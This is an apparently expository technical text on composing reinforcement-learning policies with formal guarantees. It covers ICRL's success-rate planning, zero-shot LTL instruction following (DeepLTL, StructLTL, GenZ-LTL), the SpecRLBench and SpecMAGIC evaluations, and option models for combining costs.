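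A plan with a predicted success rate of 0.95 therefore succeeds at least 95% of the time in the environment. The proof goes as follows:

1. The model's probability of reaching the goal is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences of subsystems that lead there. A sequence's probability is the product of the minimum rates p_c of its subsystems, multiplied by the probabilities with which the plan selects them.
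2. Every such sequence corresponds to a set of runs in the environment, namely those in which the same subsystems succeed in the same order.
3. This set of runs is at least as probable as the sequence in the model. At the start of each subsystem, the robot is in some entry state, and the distribution of these states is unknown. But the success rate is at least p_c from each of them, so it is also at least p_c on average, whatever the distribution.
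4. The sets for different sequences don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at least the model's prediction.

Step 3 does not depend on how the robot reached the entry region. DiRL's bound uses success rates measured from the states in which the robot arrives along one particular path, and those rates can change if a different policy runs first. A rate that holds from every entry state remains valid whichever policy runs first.

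The drawback is that a single bad entry state determines the guaranteed success probability for the whole region. In the earlier example of the hall with a trench, the last sub-task succeeded with probability 0.50 from the west side and 0.90 from the east. A subsystem that can start anywhere in the hall can guarantee only 0.50. The model then predicts a success probability of 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 through the west door and 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 through the east door. The planner therefore picks the west door, as DiRL does, although the east route actually succeeds 81% of the time.

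A designer can avoid this by dividing the hall into two entry regions, each with its own subsystem. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) uses a more detailed model, whose states include the robot's location in the room and the exit it is heading for. A planner using this model doesn't have to describe a whole region with one number, but the model has many more states.

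### From one required rate to many

The theorem also works in reverse. If some choice of minimum rates lets the model reach its goal with probability 0.95, then policies that meet those rates are good enough for the task. There are usually many such choices, and Neary and colleagues look for the one with the smallest sum. Let x(g, c) be the expected number of times that the planner starts subsystem c in group g. The problem is to minimise

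Σ p_c

subject to four constraints:

- **Flow:** Σ_c x(g, c) = start(g) + Σ x(g′, c′) · p_c′ for every group g except the goal and the failure state. The last sum covers every subsystem c′ that leads to g, and start(g) is 1 for the initial group and 0 for all others. The planner therefore starts a subsystem in g exactly as often as the robot arrives there, either at the beginning or through an earlier success.
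- **No negative counts:** x(g, c) ≥ 0.
- **Valid probabilities:** 0 ≤ p_c ≤ 1.
- **Required success:** Σ x(g′, c′) · p_c′ ≥ 0.95, where the sum covers the subsystems that lead to the goal. The robot can reach the goal only once, so this sum is the probability that it gets there.

The solution also determines the plan. In group g, the planner selects c with probability x(g, c) divided by the sum of the counts for g.

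For a route with only two subsystems, a and b, the planner starts a once and starts b with probability p_a. The last constraint then becomes p_a · p_b ≥ 0.95. The sum p_a + p_b is smallest when both rates are √0.95, or about 0.975. A subsystem that the plan never uses can have a minimum rate of 0, so it needs no training.

The problem is bilinear because it multiplies unknown counts by unknown rates, which makes it harder to solve than a linear one. Neary and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which can find the global optimum for problems of this size.

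The sum of the rates is a crude measure of effort. Rates of 1 and 0.95 for the two subsystems add up to 1.95, compared with 1.949 for the equal split, so the objective hardly distinguishes between them, even though a policy that never fails may be impossible to learn. The objective also treats an empty room and a room full of lava as equally difficult. Before training, it mainly favours routes with few subsystems, because each additional one adds almost 1 to the sum.

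### Training, measuring and re-planning

Only training can show how difficult a sub-task is. The algorithm, iterative compositional reinforcement learning (ICRL), therefore solves the optimisation problem again after every round of training:

1. **Set the minimum rates.** ICRL solves the problem above with the latest measurements as extra constraints.
2. **Choose a subsystem.** It picks the one with the largest gap between its minimum rate and its measured rate.
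3. **Train.** It trains that subsystem's policy for a fixed number of steps, 50,000 in the labyrinth. Practice runs start from randomly chosen entry states.
4. **Measure.** It runs the new policy 300 times and records how often it succeeds. The minimum rate for this subsystem may not be set below this figure from now on, since the policy already achieves it.
5. **Check the budget.** If the subsystem has used up its training budget, the measured rate also becomes an upper limit on its minimum rate.
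6. **Plan.** ICRL uses the measured rates to find the plan with the highest predicted success. It stops if the prediction meets the requirement, and otherwise returns to step 1.

Under the constraint from step 4, the objective counts only improvements over the measured success rates. A finished subsystem therefore adds nothing to a plan's objective value, which favors plans that reuse subsystems ICRL has already trained.

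The upper limit in step 5 makes ICRL stop pursuing a route. It assumes that a policy has stopped improving when its budget runs out, which may not be true. But it guarantees that the loop ends, because eventually either some plan meets the requirement or every budget runs out and no plan meets it. In the second case, the designer can accept a lower overall success rate, allow more training, or add further sub-tasks.

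Step 3 can use any learning algorithm and reward. In the labyrinth, Neary and colleagues used a sparse reward of 1 for reaching an exit state, discounted with γ = 0.99. The discounting may have made some policies faster but less reliable. This can't distort the plan, however, because ICRL measures success separately.

Step 4 measures the average success rate over random entry states, but the theorem requires a minimum success rate that holds for all of them. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and Verma, 2023) trains each policy together with a certificate instead of relying on test runs.

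### Crossing the labyrinth

The main experiment uses a grid version of the labyrinth. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-left corner with a probability of at least 0.95. Its position and orientation give 1,600 possible states. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and 10% of the time it slips and carries out one of the other two actions. Touching lava ends the run.

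The shortest route goes straight down through the rooms with lava and needs four subsystems, numbered 0, 4, 5 and 9. A longer route avoids the lava and needs five: 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11. As the objective would suggest, ICRL started with the shorter route. The table shows the minimum rates at two points in training:

| Subsystems | After 600,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lava route) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
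| 4 (lava route, top lava room) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 9 (lava route) | 1.00 each | 1.00 each |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 (detour) | 0 each | 0.99 each |
| 11 (detour) | 0.57 | 0.99 |

After 600,000 steps, subsystems 5 and 9 had minimum rates of 1.00, so the other two had to succeed with a combined probability of 0.95. An equal split gives about 0.975 each, which appears as 0.97 in the table. The plan didn't use subsystem 11 at this point, so its value of 0.57 is probably a rate it had already achieved.

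Because of the slips, subsystem 4's success rate stalled at 0.88 and never reached its minimum. The subsystem had used up its budget of 500,000 training steps by the time training totaled 800,000 steps. Even if the other three subsystems never failed, the lava route could not succeed more than 88% of the time. ICRL therefore switched to the detour and set a minimum of 0.99 for each of the detour's five subsystems, which gives a product of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Once the subsystems had met these minimums, the success rate for the whole task rose above 0.95. The model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates throughout training.

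The whole process took about 1.5 million steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop, and more than half came before the switch to the detour. Nothing in the optimisation problem indicates that one room is harder than another, whereas a person who saw the lava on the map might have started with the detour. Three of the twelve subsystems (2, 6 and 7) still had minimum rates of 0 after a million steps.

The original paper also reports ten repetitions with different random seeds. Subsystem 4 reached a success rate of about 0.8 in some and never learned to pass the lava in others, but by 1.4 million steps all ten had found a plan that met the requirement. The loop could compensate for unreliable learning in the lava room because there was another route to the goal. In a labyrinth with only the lava route, the same algorithm would have reported that the problem had no solution.

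Neary and colleagues also trained a single policy for the whole labyrinth with the same learning algorithm and network. This policy needed roughly 30 million steps, while ICRL needed fewer than 2 million. They call the comparison unfair because ICRL knew the entry and exit states of every room in advance, while the single policy received a reward only at the end.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the calculated minimum rates contributed. Training all twelve subsystems to the limit of their budgets would have taken 6 million steps and presumably produced the same five good policies. On that estimate, splitting the task cut the number of training steps by a factor of about five, and choosing which subsystems to train cut it by a further factor of three or four. The step counts also leave out the test runs. At 50,000 training steps per round, 1.5 million steps take 30 rounds, which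 add 9,000 test runs.

### Camera images and a rolling ball

In the extended version, Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that receives only a 140-by-140-pixel colour image of its immediate surroundings. The planner worked as before. When a subsystem succeeds, the robot must be in that subsystem's exit region, so the planner can determine which subsystems can start next without the robot's exact state. This requires a signal that the robot has reached an exit, which the experiment assumed was available.

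With images, the subsystem for the top lava room did better, reaching a success rate of 0.94. The model predicted 0.91 for the whole lava route, four percentage points below the required rate, so ICRL again switched to the detour.

In another version, a ball rolls through the labyrinth in a physics simulator. The state is the ball's position and velocity, and an action is a push of up to 1 newton in any horizontal direction. Entering or leaving a room counts only if the ball is within half a metre of a given point and moving no faster than half a metre per second. The speed limit prevents a policy from meeting its requirement by sending the ball through the door too fast for the next policy to control.

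The sparse reward was not enough here, so at every step the agent also received a negative reward proportional to its distance from the exit. The agent could then have stopped these losses by rolling into the lava, which ends the run, so the researchers had to add a penalty for touching it. The required success rate limits the damage from such a mistake in the reward, because a policy that learned to enter the lava would have a measured success rate of 0 and the planner would not rely on it.

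ICRL again tried the lava route first, and met the requirement after 450,000 steps. A single policy did not meet it in more than 13 million steps. The objection to the grid comparison also applies here, because only ICRL had the intermediate regions.

### Moving to new labyrinths

A subsystem's success rate doesn't depend on what comes before or after it, so it can be carried over to a new task. Neary and colleagues tested this with the rolling ball in four labyrinths, each a different arrangement of the same six rooms. Each policy now observed the ball's position relative to the entry point of its own room instead of the start of the labyrinth, so that moving a room didn't change the observations within it.

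The first labyrinth required three subsystems and 150,000 training steps. In the second, ICRL reused two of these subsystems and trained a new one. It found the minimum success rate for the new subsystem by solving the optimisation problem with the earlier measurements as constraints. The measured success rate in the second labyrinth matched the prediction.

By the fourth labyrinth, ICRL already had policies for every room on its route. Before taking any steps in the new labyrinth, it found a plan and predicted that the plan would meet the required success rate of 0.95. The optimisation problem also penalises routes through familiar rooms less, so ICRL tends to choose plans that need little new training.

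This works because the copies of a room are identical and the ball enters each copy with the same range of positions and speeds. If the floor were more slippery in one copy, the old success rate would no longer apply, and the high-level model would not reflect the difference.

### Drawing the regions by hand

Neary and colleagues tested the framework on a physical wheeled robot. The robot had to drive to a location beyond a building, passing it on either side, with a success rate of at least 0.95. They defined ten subsystems by hand and trained them in a simple simulation. They then tested the complete system in a more detailed simulation that included the robot's own software, and finally on the robot itself.

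For the route used first, 100 test runs per subsystem gave success rates between 0.90 and 1.00. Only subsystem 4, at 0.90, was below its calculated minimum of 0.95. After further training, it succeeded in all its test runs.

The published minimum rates for this route are 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.97. If the six subsystems run one after another, as the description of the route suggests, these rates multiply to about 0.90, less than the required 0.95. With the improved subsystem, the final system's measured rates multiply to 0.951, which meets the requirement but leaves almost no room for measurement error.

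The researchers then blocked the route with a barricade and added it to the simulation. The success rate of one subsystem dropped to 0 and did not recover within its training budget, so the planner chose a route on the other side of the building. It kept the first and last subsystems, so only the four in between needed training. The new plan succeeded in all five runs in the detailed simulation but failed on the real robot. One subsystem never reached the heading it needed to finish, probably because the simulation did not accurately represent turns on loose gravel.

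To fix this, the researchers redrew that subsystem's entry and exit regions by hand so that it required gentler turns. These regions are also the previous subsystem's exit and the next one's entry, so they had to retrain all three. The robot then completed the task consistently. A single policy for the whole route would have needed full retraining, but the repair depended on a person who could see what was wrong and knew which headings to change.

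DiRL takes its regions from the predicates in the formula. Here, the designer supplies the entry and exit regions, the time limits and the list of subsystems, and must make sure the regions fit together. The task is only to reach a target region, but Neary and colleagues note that a product MDP can turn a temporal logic formula into such a task. In his master's thesis, *Combining Multi-Objective Planning with Reinforcement Learning to Solve Complex Tasks* (2023), Van Rijn similarly combines a high-level model with a Büchi automaton for the formula, but he still defines the sub-tasks by hand.

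A large exit region is easier to reach than a small one, but the next subsystem then has to succeed from every state in it. If the region contains a trap, like the one in the example from *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, the next subsystem always fails from the trap. The minimum success rate it can guarantee across the region is therefore 0, even if the robot almost never enters the trap. Excluding the trap from the region solves this, but makes the previous sub-task harder.

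### When every failure is final

In the high-level model, a robot that touches lava and a robot that is one step from the exit when time runs out both end up in the failure state. The theorem is correct for the system as built, because the real planner also stops as soon as a subsystem fails to reach its exit in time. But the predicted success rate can be much lower than what the same policies could achieve if the planner let them try again.

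Suppose a subsystem reaches its exit in 88% of attempts and touches lava in 2%. In the remaining 10%, it runs out of time in a safe place from which it could start again. If every new attempt has the same chances, its success rate with unlimited retries is

0.88 + 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.10² × 0.88 + … = 0.88 / 0.90 ≈ 0.978

This is above the 0.975 that the lava route required from its weak subsystem, so the planner could have kept the shorter route. Whether retries would have helped in the actual labyrinth depends on how many failures were timeouts. Similarly, a robot that leaves a room through the wrong door counts as failing, even if another subsystem could take over from there.

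The pessimism can make ICRL train policies for longer than necessary, or report that a task is impossible when it isn't. But the model needs only one number per subsystem, and it counts any outcome the designer overlooked as a failure, so overlooked outcomes can't make the prediction too high. To include retries, the designer would have to add states for the places where the robot gets stuck, provide subsystems that can start there, and measure how often each outcome occurs. The lower bound should still hold as long as the probability used for each outcome is itself a lower bound from every entry state, and the remaining probability is assigned to failure.

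## Carrying out new specifications without retraining

DiRL, LSTS and ICRL train a separate policy for each sub-task. Some of these policies can be reused, as in Neary and colleagues' rearranged labyrinths, but a new formula may contain sub-tasks that no existing policy covers. Among zones of four colours, for example, an agent may have to reach any one colour while avoiding any subset of the other three, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible sub-tasks. With twelve letters instead of four colours, there are 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576.

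A single network can cover all of these if it receives a description of the sub-task as an extra input. The agent practises random sub-tasks, so nobody has to write a formula until training is over. Researchers call this zero-shot generalisation because the agent gets no practice on the new formula. The formula can combine familiar propositions in new ways, but a policy trained on four colours can't look for a fifth.

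### How DeepLTL works

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give the network a whole sequence of reach-avoid sub-tasks:

σ = ((A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …, (Aₙ⁺, Aₙ⁻))

Each A is a set of assignments, where an assignment lists the propositions that are true at one moment. An assignment in Aᵢ⁺ completes step i, and one in Aᵢ⁻ fails it. Every practice run starts with a random sequence. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the last step, −1 for a failure, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the run. Training begins with single goals and moves on to longer sequences with more to avoid. Training produces a policy π(s, σ) and a value function V(s, σ), which estimates the discounted reward for carrying out σ from state s.

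Suppose the new formula is F purple ∧ F green, so the agent has to visit a purple and a green zone in either order. DeepLTL then proceeds as follows:

1. **Translate.** It turns the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This one has four states: neither colour visited, only purple, only green, and both.
2. **List the paths.** A depth-first search finds every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. There are two paths here, one for each order. The cycle is simply the last state, which the automaton never leaves.
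3. **Write each path as a sequence.** For every transition on the path, A⁺ contains the assignments that cause it, and A⁻ those that lead to some other automaton state. The purple-first path becomes "reach purple while avoiding green, then reach green".
4. **Score the sequences.** DeepLTL calculates V(s, σ) for each sequence from the agent's current state and picks the highest.
5. **Act.** The policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state, and DeepLTL then chooses again from the new state.

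For an endless task, DeepLTL repeats the cycle a fixed number of times to get a finite sequence.

The avoid sets from step 3 can be needlessly strict. The purple-first sequence forbids green, although visiting green early normally does no harm. Jackermeier and Abate therefore keep an assignment in A⁻ only if it leads to an automaton state whose best sequence has a value at least λ lower than that of the current sequence. The designer has to choose λ.

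The value used in step 4 is discounted, so it is not a probability of success, and DeepLTL can choose a quick, risky route over a slow, safe one. Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off because they consider efficiency important in practice. Their method also works with eventual discounting, which discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps between them.

DeepLTL also has no counterpart to DiRL's measured success rates. Its planner relies on a learned estimate for a sequence that the agent may never have tried, so it can't give a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

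In experiments, the estimates were good enough for DeepLTL to succeed in 86% to 100% of runs on sixteen complex finite formulas, after 15 million training steps in each of three simulated environments. Success rates ranged from 7% to 100% for LTL2Action, whose network takes the formula's syntax tree as input, and from 0% to 100% for GCRL-LTL, which learns to reach single propositions and searches the automaton for a path. On one formula in a grid of letters, DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL both always succeeded, but DeepLTL took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6.

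### Seeing one sub-task or the whole sequence

A policy that receives only its next goal can waste steps even when the planner has chosen the right order. If the task is to visit blue and then green, the policy heads for the nearest blue zone, which may be far from any green one. If it also receives the green goal, it can choose a blue zone on the way to a green one.

In some environments the wrong first move loses the whole task. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed a common test environment, in which a robot drives among coloured zones, so that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. As an invented example, suppose the nearest purple zone is 50 steps away and the nearest green zone 150, and that visiting green and then purple takes 320 steps. With γ = 0.998, the values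 are:

| What the agent scores | Purple first | Green first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the next goal | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| The whole sequence | 0 | 0.53 |

An agent that scores only the next goal goes to purple, and the second goal no longer exists.

Jackermeier and colleagues measured this effect with three methods. GenZ-LTL (2025) gives its policy only the current sub-task, while DeepLTL and their own method, StructLTL, use the whole sequence of sub-tasks. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

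| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and green in any order | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| Purple or red, then green | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| Yellow before any red, then green; purple at any time | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| Red, then yellow, then green without more red; purple at any time | 13% | 47% | 81% |

If the agent went to the closer colour, one would expect it to succeed about half the time on the first two tasks. It has one chance to choose purple too early in each of those tasks, two in the third task and three in the fourth.

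The second task also shows that looking ahead depends on both the planner and the policy. Purple and red cause the same transition in the automaton, so DeepLTL lists only one sequence, and its policy has to choose between the two colours. StructLTL lists a separate sequence for each colour and compares them using the value function. This may explain why DeepLTL did worse here than on the first task while StructLTL did not, although DeepLTL's result has an uncertainty of ±23 percentage points.

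In this environment, DeepLTL's test for what to avoid does not flag purple. The test compares values at the agent's current state, before the agent has entered purple. The green zones still exist at that point, so "reach green", the task that would remain after purple, has a high value. The policy must therefore have learned in training that purple removes green.

Robust sub-task learning handles a similar problem by preparing for the worst next sub-task. If the formula is known, the policy can instead prepare for the sub-task that will follow. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) already used this idea. Its options depend on later sub-goals, and its value function takes the whole sequence of sub-goals as input and learns from the returns of complete multi-step attempts. According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method does not handle conjunctions or endless tasks,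 and it ignores safety when planning.

Looking ahead makes learning harder, because the network has to process many more inputs. In a test by Jackermeier and colleagues, a version of StructLTL that was given only the current step learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower performance than the full version. GenZ-LTL also does well where early choices have no lasting effects. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of runs on the five formulas that didn't require green before purple, and usually took fewer steps than StructLTL.

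### Describing sub-tasks by their structure

Lists of assignments become unwieldy when several propositions can be true at once. Suppose four propositions, a to d, can be true in any combination, and a sub-task requires a to be true and c to be false. DeepLTL has to list all four assignments that qualify: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. It also learns a separate embedding (a vector of numbers that represents an input) for each assignment, so nothing in the input indicates that {a, b} and {a, d} both contain a.

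StructLTL replaces the list with the formula a ∧ ¬c. It finds the shortest such formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool for simplifying digital circuits, and builds an embedding from the formula's parts. Each proposition has its own vector, a learned transformation represents "not", and one small network combines vectors joined by "and" while another combines those joined by "or". An attention mechanism then adjusts the current step's embedding using the later steps, giving less weight to those further ahead.

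StructLTL also drops DeepLTL's threshold λ. It avoids an assignment only if that assignment would make the specification impossible to satisfy or undo progress along the chosen path.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the formulas in a simulated warehouse, where an agent carries crates and vases between regions. In training, conjunctions joined at most two propositions, but the test tasks needed three, such as being in region A with both a crate and a vase. On six such tasks, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL and 45% to 77% for a version of GenZ-LTL. The gap was widest when the agent also had to put both objects down in the region. When that region was A, StructLTL succeeded in 96% of runs, DeepLTL in 4% and GenZ-LTL in 59%.

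The comparison with GenZ-LTL needs some caution because, in the zone environment, GenZ-LTL replaces the robot's distance readings for every colour with two sets, one for what it should reach and one for what it should avoid. "Reach green" and "reach red" then become the same task for the network, which makes learning much easier. The warehouse doesn't provide the identical sensor readings for every proposition that this method requires, so the researchers used a weaker version there. The method also has to be designed by hand for each environment, while StructLTL's encoding needs only the formula.

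Planning was fast in these tests. For formulas with 2 to 12 nested goals, building the automaton took about 0.35 to 0.42 seconds, and each run of the network took 0.2 milliseconds. But in the worst case the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The number of paths can also become very large. If the agent may visit ten zones in any order, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) paths, and both DeepLTL and StructLTL list them all before choosing one.

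### SpecRLBench

Most of these methods were tested by their own designers in a few environments. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them on a common benchmark with 19 environment variants. The main environments are a grid with twelve letters, a plane with coloured zones, and a simulated robot arm that must reach some coloured regions and avoid others. Variants replace the simple planar robot with a wheeled car or a four-legged "ant", replace distance readings with camera images, restrict what the agent can see, or make the zones move.

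All methods trained for 15 million steps and used networks of the same size for choosing actions and estimating values. The table shows success rates for in-distribution / out-of-distribution formulas. In-distribution formulas came from the same distribution as the training tasks, while out-of-distribution formulas were longer, with five goals instead of two or three. RAD-embeddings trains a network to represent automata before it trains the policy.

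| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 / 1% | 58 / 4% | 37 / 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 66% | 85 / 63% | 90 / 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 / 79% | 92 / 69% | 96 / 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83 / 70% | 84 / 71% | 98 / 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 94% | 98 / 96% | 100 / 100% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop on longer formulas to structures that the networks didn't encounter in training. Length alone would also lower the success rate, because every additional goal is another chance to fail. The in-distribution formulas for zones have 2.6 goals on average. If every goal carried the same risk, DeepLTL's success rate of 84% at that length would fall to about 71% for five goals, which matches its actual result. GenZ-LTL's 96% also matches this estimate. The same calculation gives about 85% for RAD-embeddings and about 35% for LTL2Action, but their actual rates were 69% and 4%.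 The unfamiliar structure therefore seems to hurt methods that encode a whole formula or automaton much more than those that work with sub-tasks.

On the longer letter formulas, DeepLTL violated the specification in only 3% of runs but ran out of time in 27%. Successful runs took 14 steps on average and the limit was 75, so the agent had probably got stuck in the runs that timed out. On the longer zone formulas, it violated the specification in 13% of runs and ran out of time in 16%.

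Endless tasks exposed more safety problems. DeepLTL's violation rate was between 3% and 37%, depending on the environment and the type of task, and GCRL-LTL's was between 18% and 56%. GenZ-LTL's never exceeded 5%. Guo and colleagues blame the thresholds that DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL use to decide what to avoid, since a good threshold for one formula may be wrong for another. GenZ-LTL instead treats safety as a separate constraint in training. However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, and GenZ-LTL also benefits from simplified sensor readings.

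Guo and colleagues designed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark. They used the other methods' official code, but in the main tests visiting one zone never removes another, so a short-sighted choice at worst wastes time. StructLTL's designers added disappearing zones, where GenZ-LTL is bound to do badly. Each team's method did better in its own environments. The two sets of results are compatible, because a policy that is given one sub-task at a time generalises very well to longer formulas, provided that the way it completes one sub-task doesn't interfere with the next.

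All the methods did worse with more complex robots, camera images, limited sight or moving zones. Guo and colleagues also point out that coloured zones are far simpler than real applications.

### Several agents

A formula can also specify a task for a team of agents. In the benchmark's test with two agents, a coordinator followed the shortest path through the automaton and gave each agent its part of every sub-task. The agents used policies trained for one agent alone, and collisions didn't count. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs when the agents had independent tasks, but in 69% when both had to be in the same kind of zone at once. Of the runs with shared goals, 1% ended in a violation and the other 30% ran out of time. The agents had no way to determine when one should wait for the other.

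Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, add this coordination to the specification and leave it to the planner. Their language extends LTL with four operators for teams:

- **α Req β** means that β must happen, and α must not happen before it.
- **α EachReq β** requires β before every new occurrence of α.
- **Sync[I, α, m]** means that at least m agents from the group I satisfy α at the same moment.
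- **Async[I, α, m]** means that at least m of them satisfy α at some point, not necessarily together.

In one example, agent 1 must reach magenta without touching blue first, and agent 2 must reach blue without touching yellow first. Agent 1 may not enter magenta until agent 2 has reached blue, and both agents must be in green together at some point.

All four operators can be translated into ordinary LTL, so one automaton could in principle represent the whole task. It would be enormous for a large team. SpecMAGIC instead keeps a separate formula for each agent, one for the dependencies and one for the counts, and lists the possible sub-task sequences for each. Its planner then builds a tree in which every node records how far each formula has progressed:

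1. It picks a random node and a random selection of unfinished formulas.
2. It moves each selected formula forward by one sub-task.
3. It combines the goals of these sub-tasks and checks them against everything that any formula currently forbids. In the example, it rejects a step that sends agent 1 to magenta while the dependency formula is still waiting for agent 2 to reach blue.
4. If the step is allowed, it adds a new node. The plan is complete once every formula has reached the end of a sequence.

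Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the algorithm returns satisfies the full specification, and that if a plan exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The following averages come from ten repetitions per team size:

| Agents | States in the full automaton | Nodes in the planner's tree | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 65 |
| 5 | 1,789 | 10 | 320 |
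| 10 | more than 118,814 | 13 | 477 |

The tree stays small, but planning time still grew several hundredfold between three and ten agents.

Each agent then carries out its sub-tasks with a policy that is adapted from GenZ-LTL and uses only that agent's observations. In training, the agents practise randomly chosen sub-tasks in a shared space and lose reward for collisions. They never practise coordination, because the planner handles it by deciding when each agent may move on to its next sub-task.

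With three agents, SpecMAGIC succeeded in 95% of runs on individual tasks alone and in 91% when dependencies and counts were added. On longer formulas, the rates were 96% and 83%. ACC-MARL, the only other method the researchers found for this problem, achieved 21% on the individual tasks and 4% on the longer ones. The gap probably overstates SpecMAGIC's advantage, since ACC-MARL is designed to use the agents' exact states but received distance readings here.

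### Planner, policy or predicate

To find out whether planning or execution caused SpecMAGIC's failures, Guo and colleagues kept the trained policies and replaced the random planner with one that searches the complete automaton. For three agents, the success rates were similar on all types of specification, so the random sampling wasn't causing the failures. Since every returned plan satisfies the formula, the remaining failures arose in execution, for example when agents collided or ran through a forbidden zone. The policies also did worse in teams larger than those they had trained in, because the space became more crowded. Guo and colleagues couldn't compare the planners with four or more agents because the complete search found no plan within ten minutes.

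A plan that satisfies the formula can still be impossible to carry out in the environment. SpecMAGIC's planner takes the first valid plan it finds and doesn't estimate how likely the agents are to complete it. If entering a purple zone removed the green ones, the planner might still send an agent to purple first, a planning error that would leave a plan no policy could complete. If the planner chose green first but the robot cut through a purple zone on the way, the error would be in the policy. Success rates alone don't distinguish these errors, but a record of the chosen sequences would.

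None of these experiments measures the effect of misread predicates. DeepLTL, StructLTL and SpecMAGIC all assume a labelling function that is always correct, and SpecRLBench takes its labels from the simulator's true state even when the policy sees only camera images. Jackermeier and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method and suggest learning the labels or using pre-trained models to detect events.

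Even rare labelling errors could matter a great deal, because a single error can change the automaton's state for the rest of the run. If a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a colour at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of at least one false report in a 500-step run is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If it falsely reports the current goal, the automaton moves on and the agent skips that goal. If it falsely reports a forbidden colour, the automaton enters its failure state although the agent has done nothing wrong. A better policy can't prevent either error, and a planner that relies on the automaton's state can't detect it.

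## Adding rewards and costs to the plan

DiRL and ICRL choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. They don't account for energy use, and they account for time only when a sub-task has a time limit. But a delivery robot that succeeds on 98% of its trips and empties its battery every time may be less useful than one that succeeds on 95% and uses half the energy. To compare the two, a planner has to combine costs across sub-tasks, which is harder than combining success rates.

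### What a planner needs to know about each sub-task

In DiRL and ICRL, one number per sub-task is enough, because success rates multiply and a failure simply ends the run.

Costs and rewards are more complicated. A run that fails has still used energy, and a later sub-task uses energy only if the run gets that far. With discounting, the value of each reward also depends on how long everything before it took. Suppose a sub-task policy starts in state s and stops after τ steps in state s_τ. The value of starting it is

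V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_τ + γ^τ·V(s_τ)]

The last term is the discounted value of the exit state, and the terms before it are the rewards earned along the way. The rewards, the duration and the exit state are random and can depend on each other, so E is an average over their joint distribution.

The last term depends on which exits and durations occur together, not just on how often each occurs. For example, a sub-task might end at exit A, worth 100, or exit B, worth 0, with equal probability, and take 10 or 100 steps, also with equal probability. With γ = 0.99, the last term averages 45.2 if all the 10-step runs end at A, but 18.3 if all the 100-step runs do.

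Silver and Ciosek store what the equation needs in an option model, which has two parts:

R(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_τ]

P(s, s′) = Σ γ^τ · Pr(the option stops in s′ after τ steps), summed over all τ

R is a list with one expected reward per starting state, and P is a table of discounted exit probabilities. If option 2 runs after option 1, the model of the pair is

R = R₁ + P₁R₂ and P = P₁P₂

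The result is also an option model, so a planner can use it to build longer ones. Silver and Ciosek's algorithm builds models for several subgoals at once and uses each model, as soon as it exists, to construct the others. They applied it to path planning and to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where planning with single moves takes exponential time. It solved both in a polynomial number of iterations, even with random outcomes. However, it requires a known MDP with finitely many states.

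R and P are enough to compute averages, but not to enforce a limit on every run. For example, suppose a robot has 100 units of battery. Its first sub-task uses either 20 or 80 units, with equal probability, and is equally likely to end on the left or the right of a hall. The next sub-task uses 10 units from the left and 50 from the right. If the runs that use 80 units end on the left, the totals are 90 and 70, and the robot always finishes. If they end on the right, the totals are 130 and 30, and it runs out of power half the time. Both cases have the same average total, 80 units, and the same option model, so a planner with a battery limit needs the joint distribution of cost and exit state.

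### A choice between safe and fast

Even averages behave differently from success rates. Consider two successive sub-tasks, each with two available policies. The safe policy succeeds with probability 0.99 and costs 50, and the fast one succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs 10. The robot attempts the second sub-task only if the first succeeds. Without discounting, the rule for option models gives an average cost of C₁ + P₁C₂:

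| Plan | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then fast | 0.81 | 10 + 0.90 × 10 = 19 |
| Fast, then safe | 0.891 | 10 + 0.90 × 50 = 55 |
| Safe, then fast | 0.891 | 50 + 0.99 × 10 = 59.9 |
| Safe, then safe | 0.9801 | 50 + 0.99 × 50 = 99.5 |

The two mixed plans succeed equally often because multiplying the same success rates in a different order gives the same product. Their costs differ because failures in one plan tend to happen earlier, before the robot has incurred much cost. A planner that uses only success rates has no basis for choosing the lower-cost plan.

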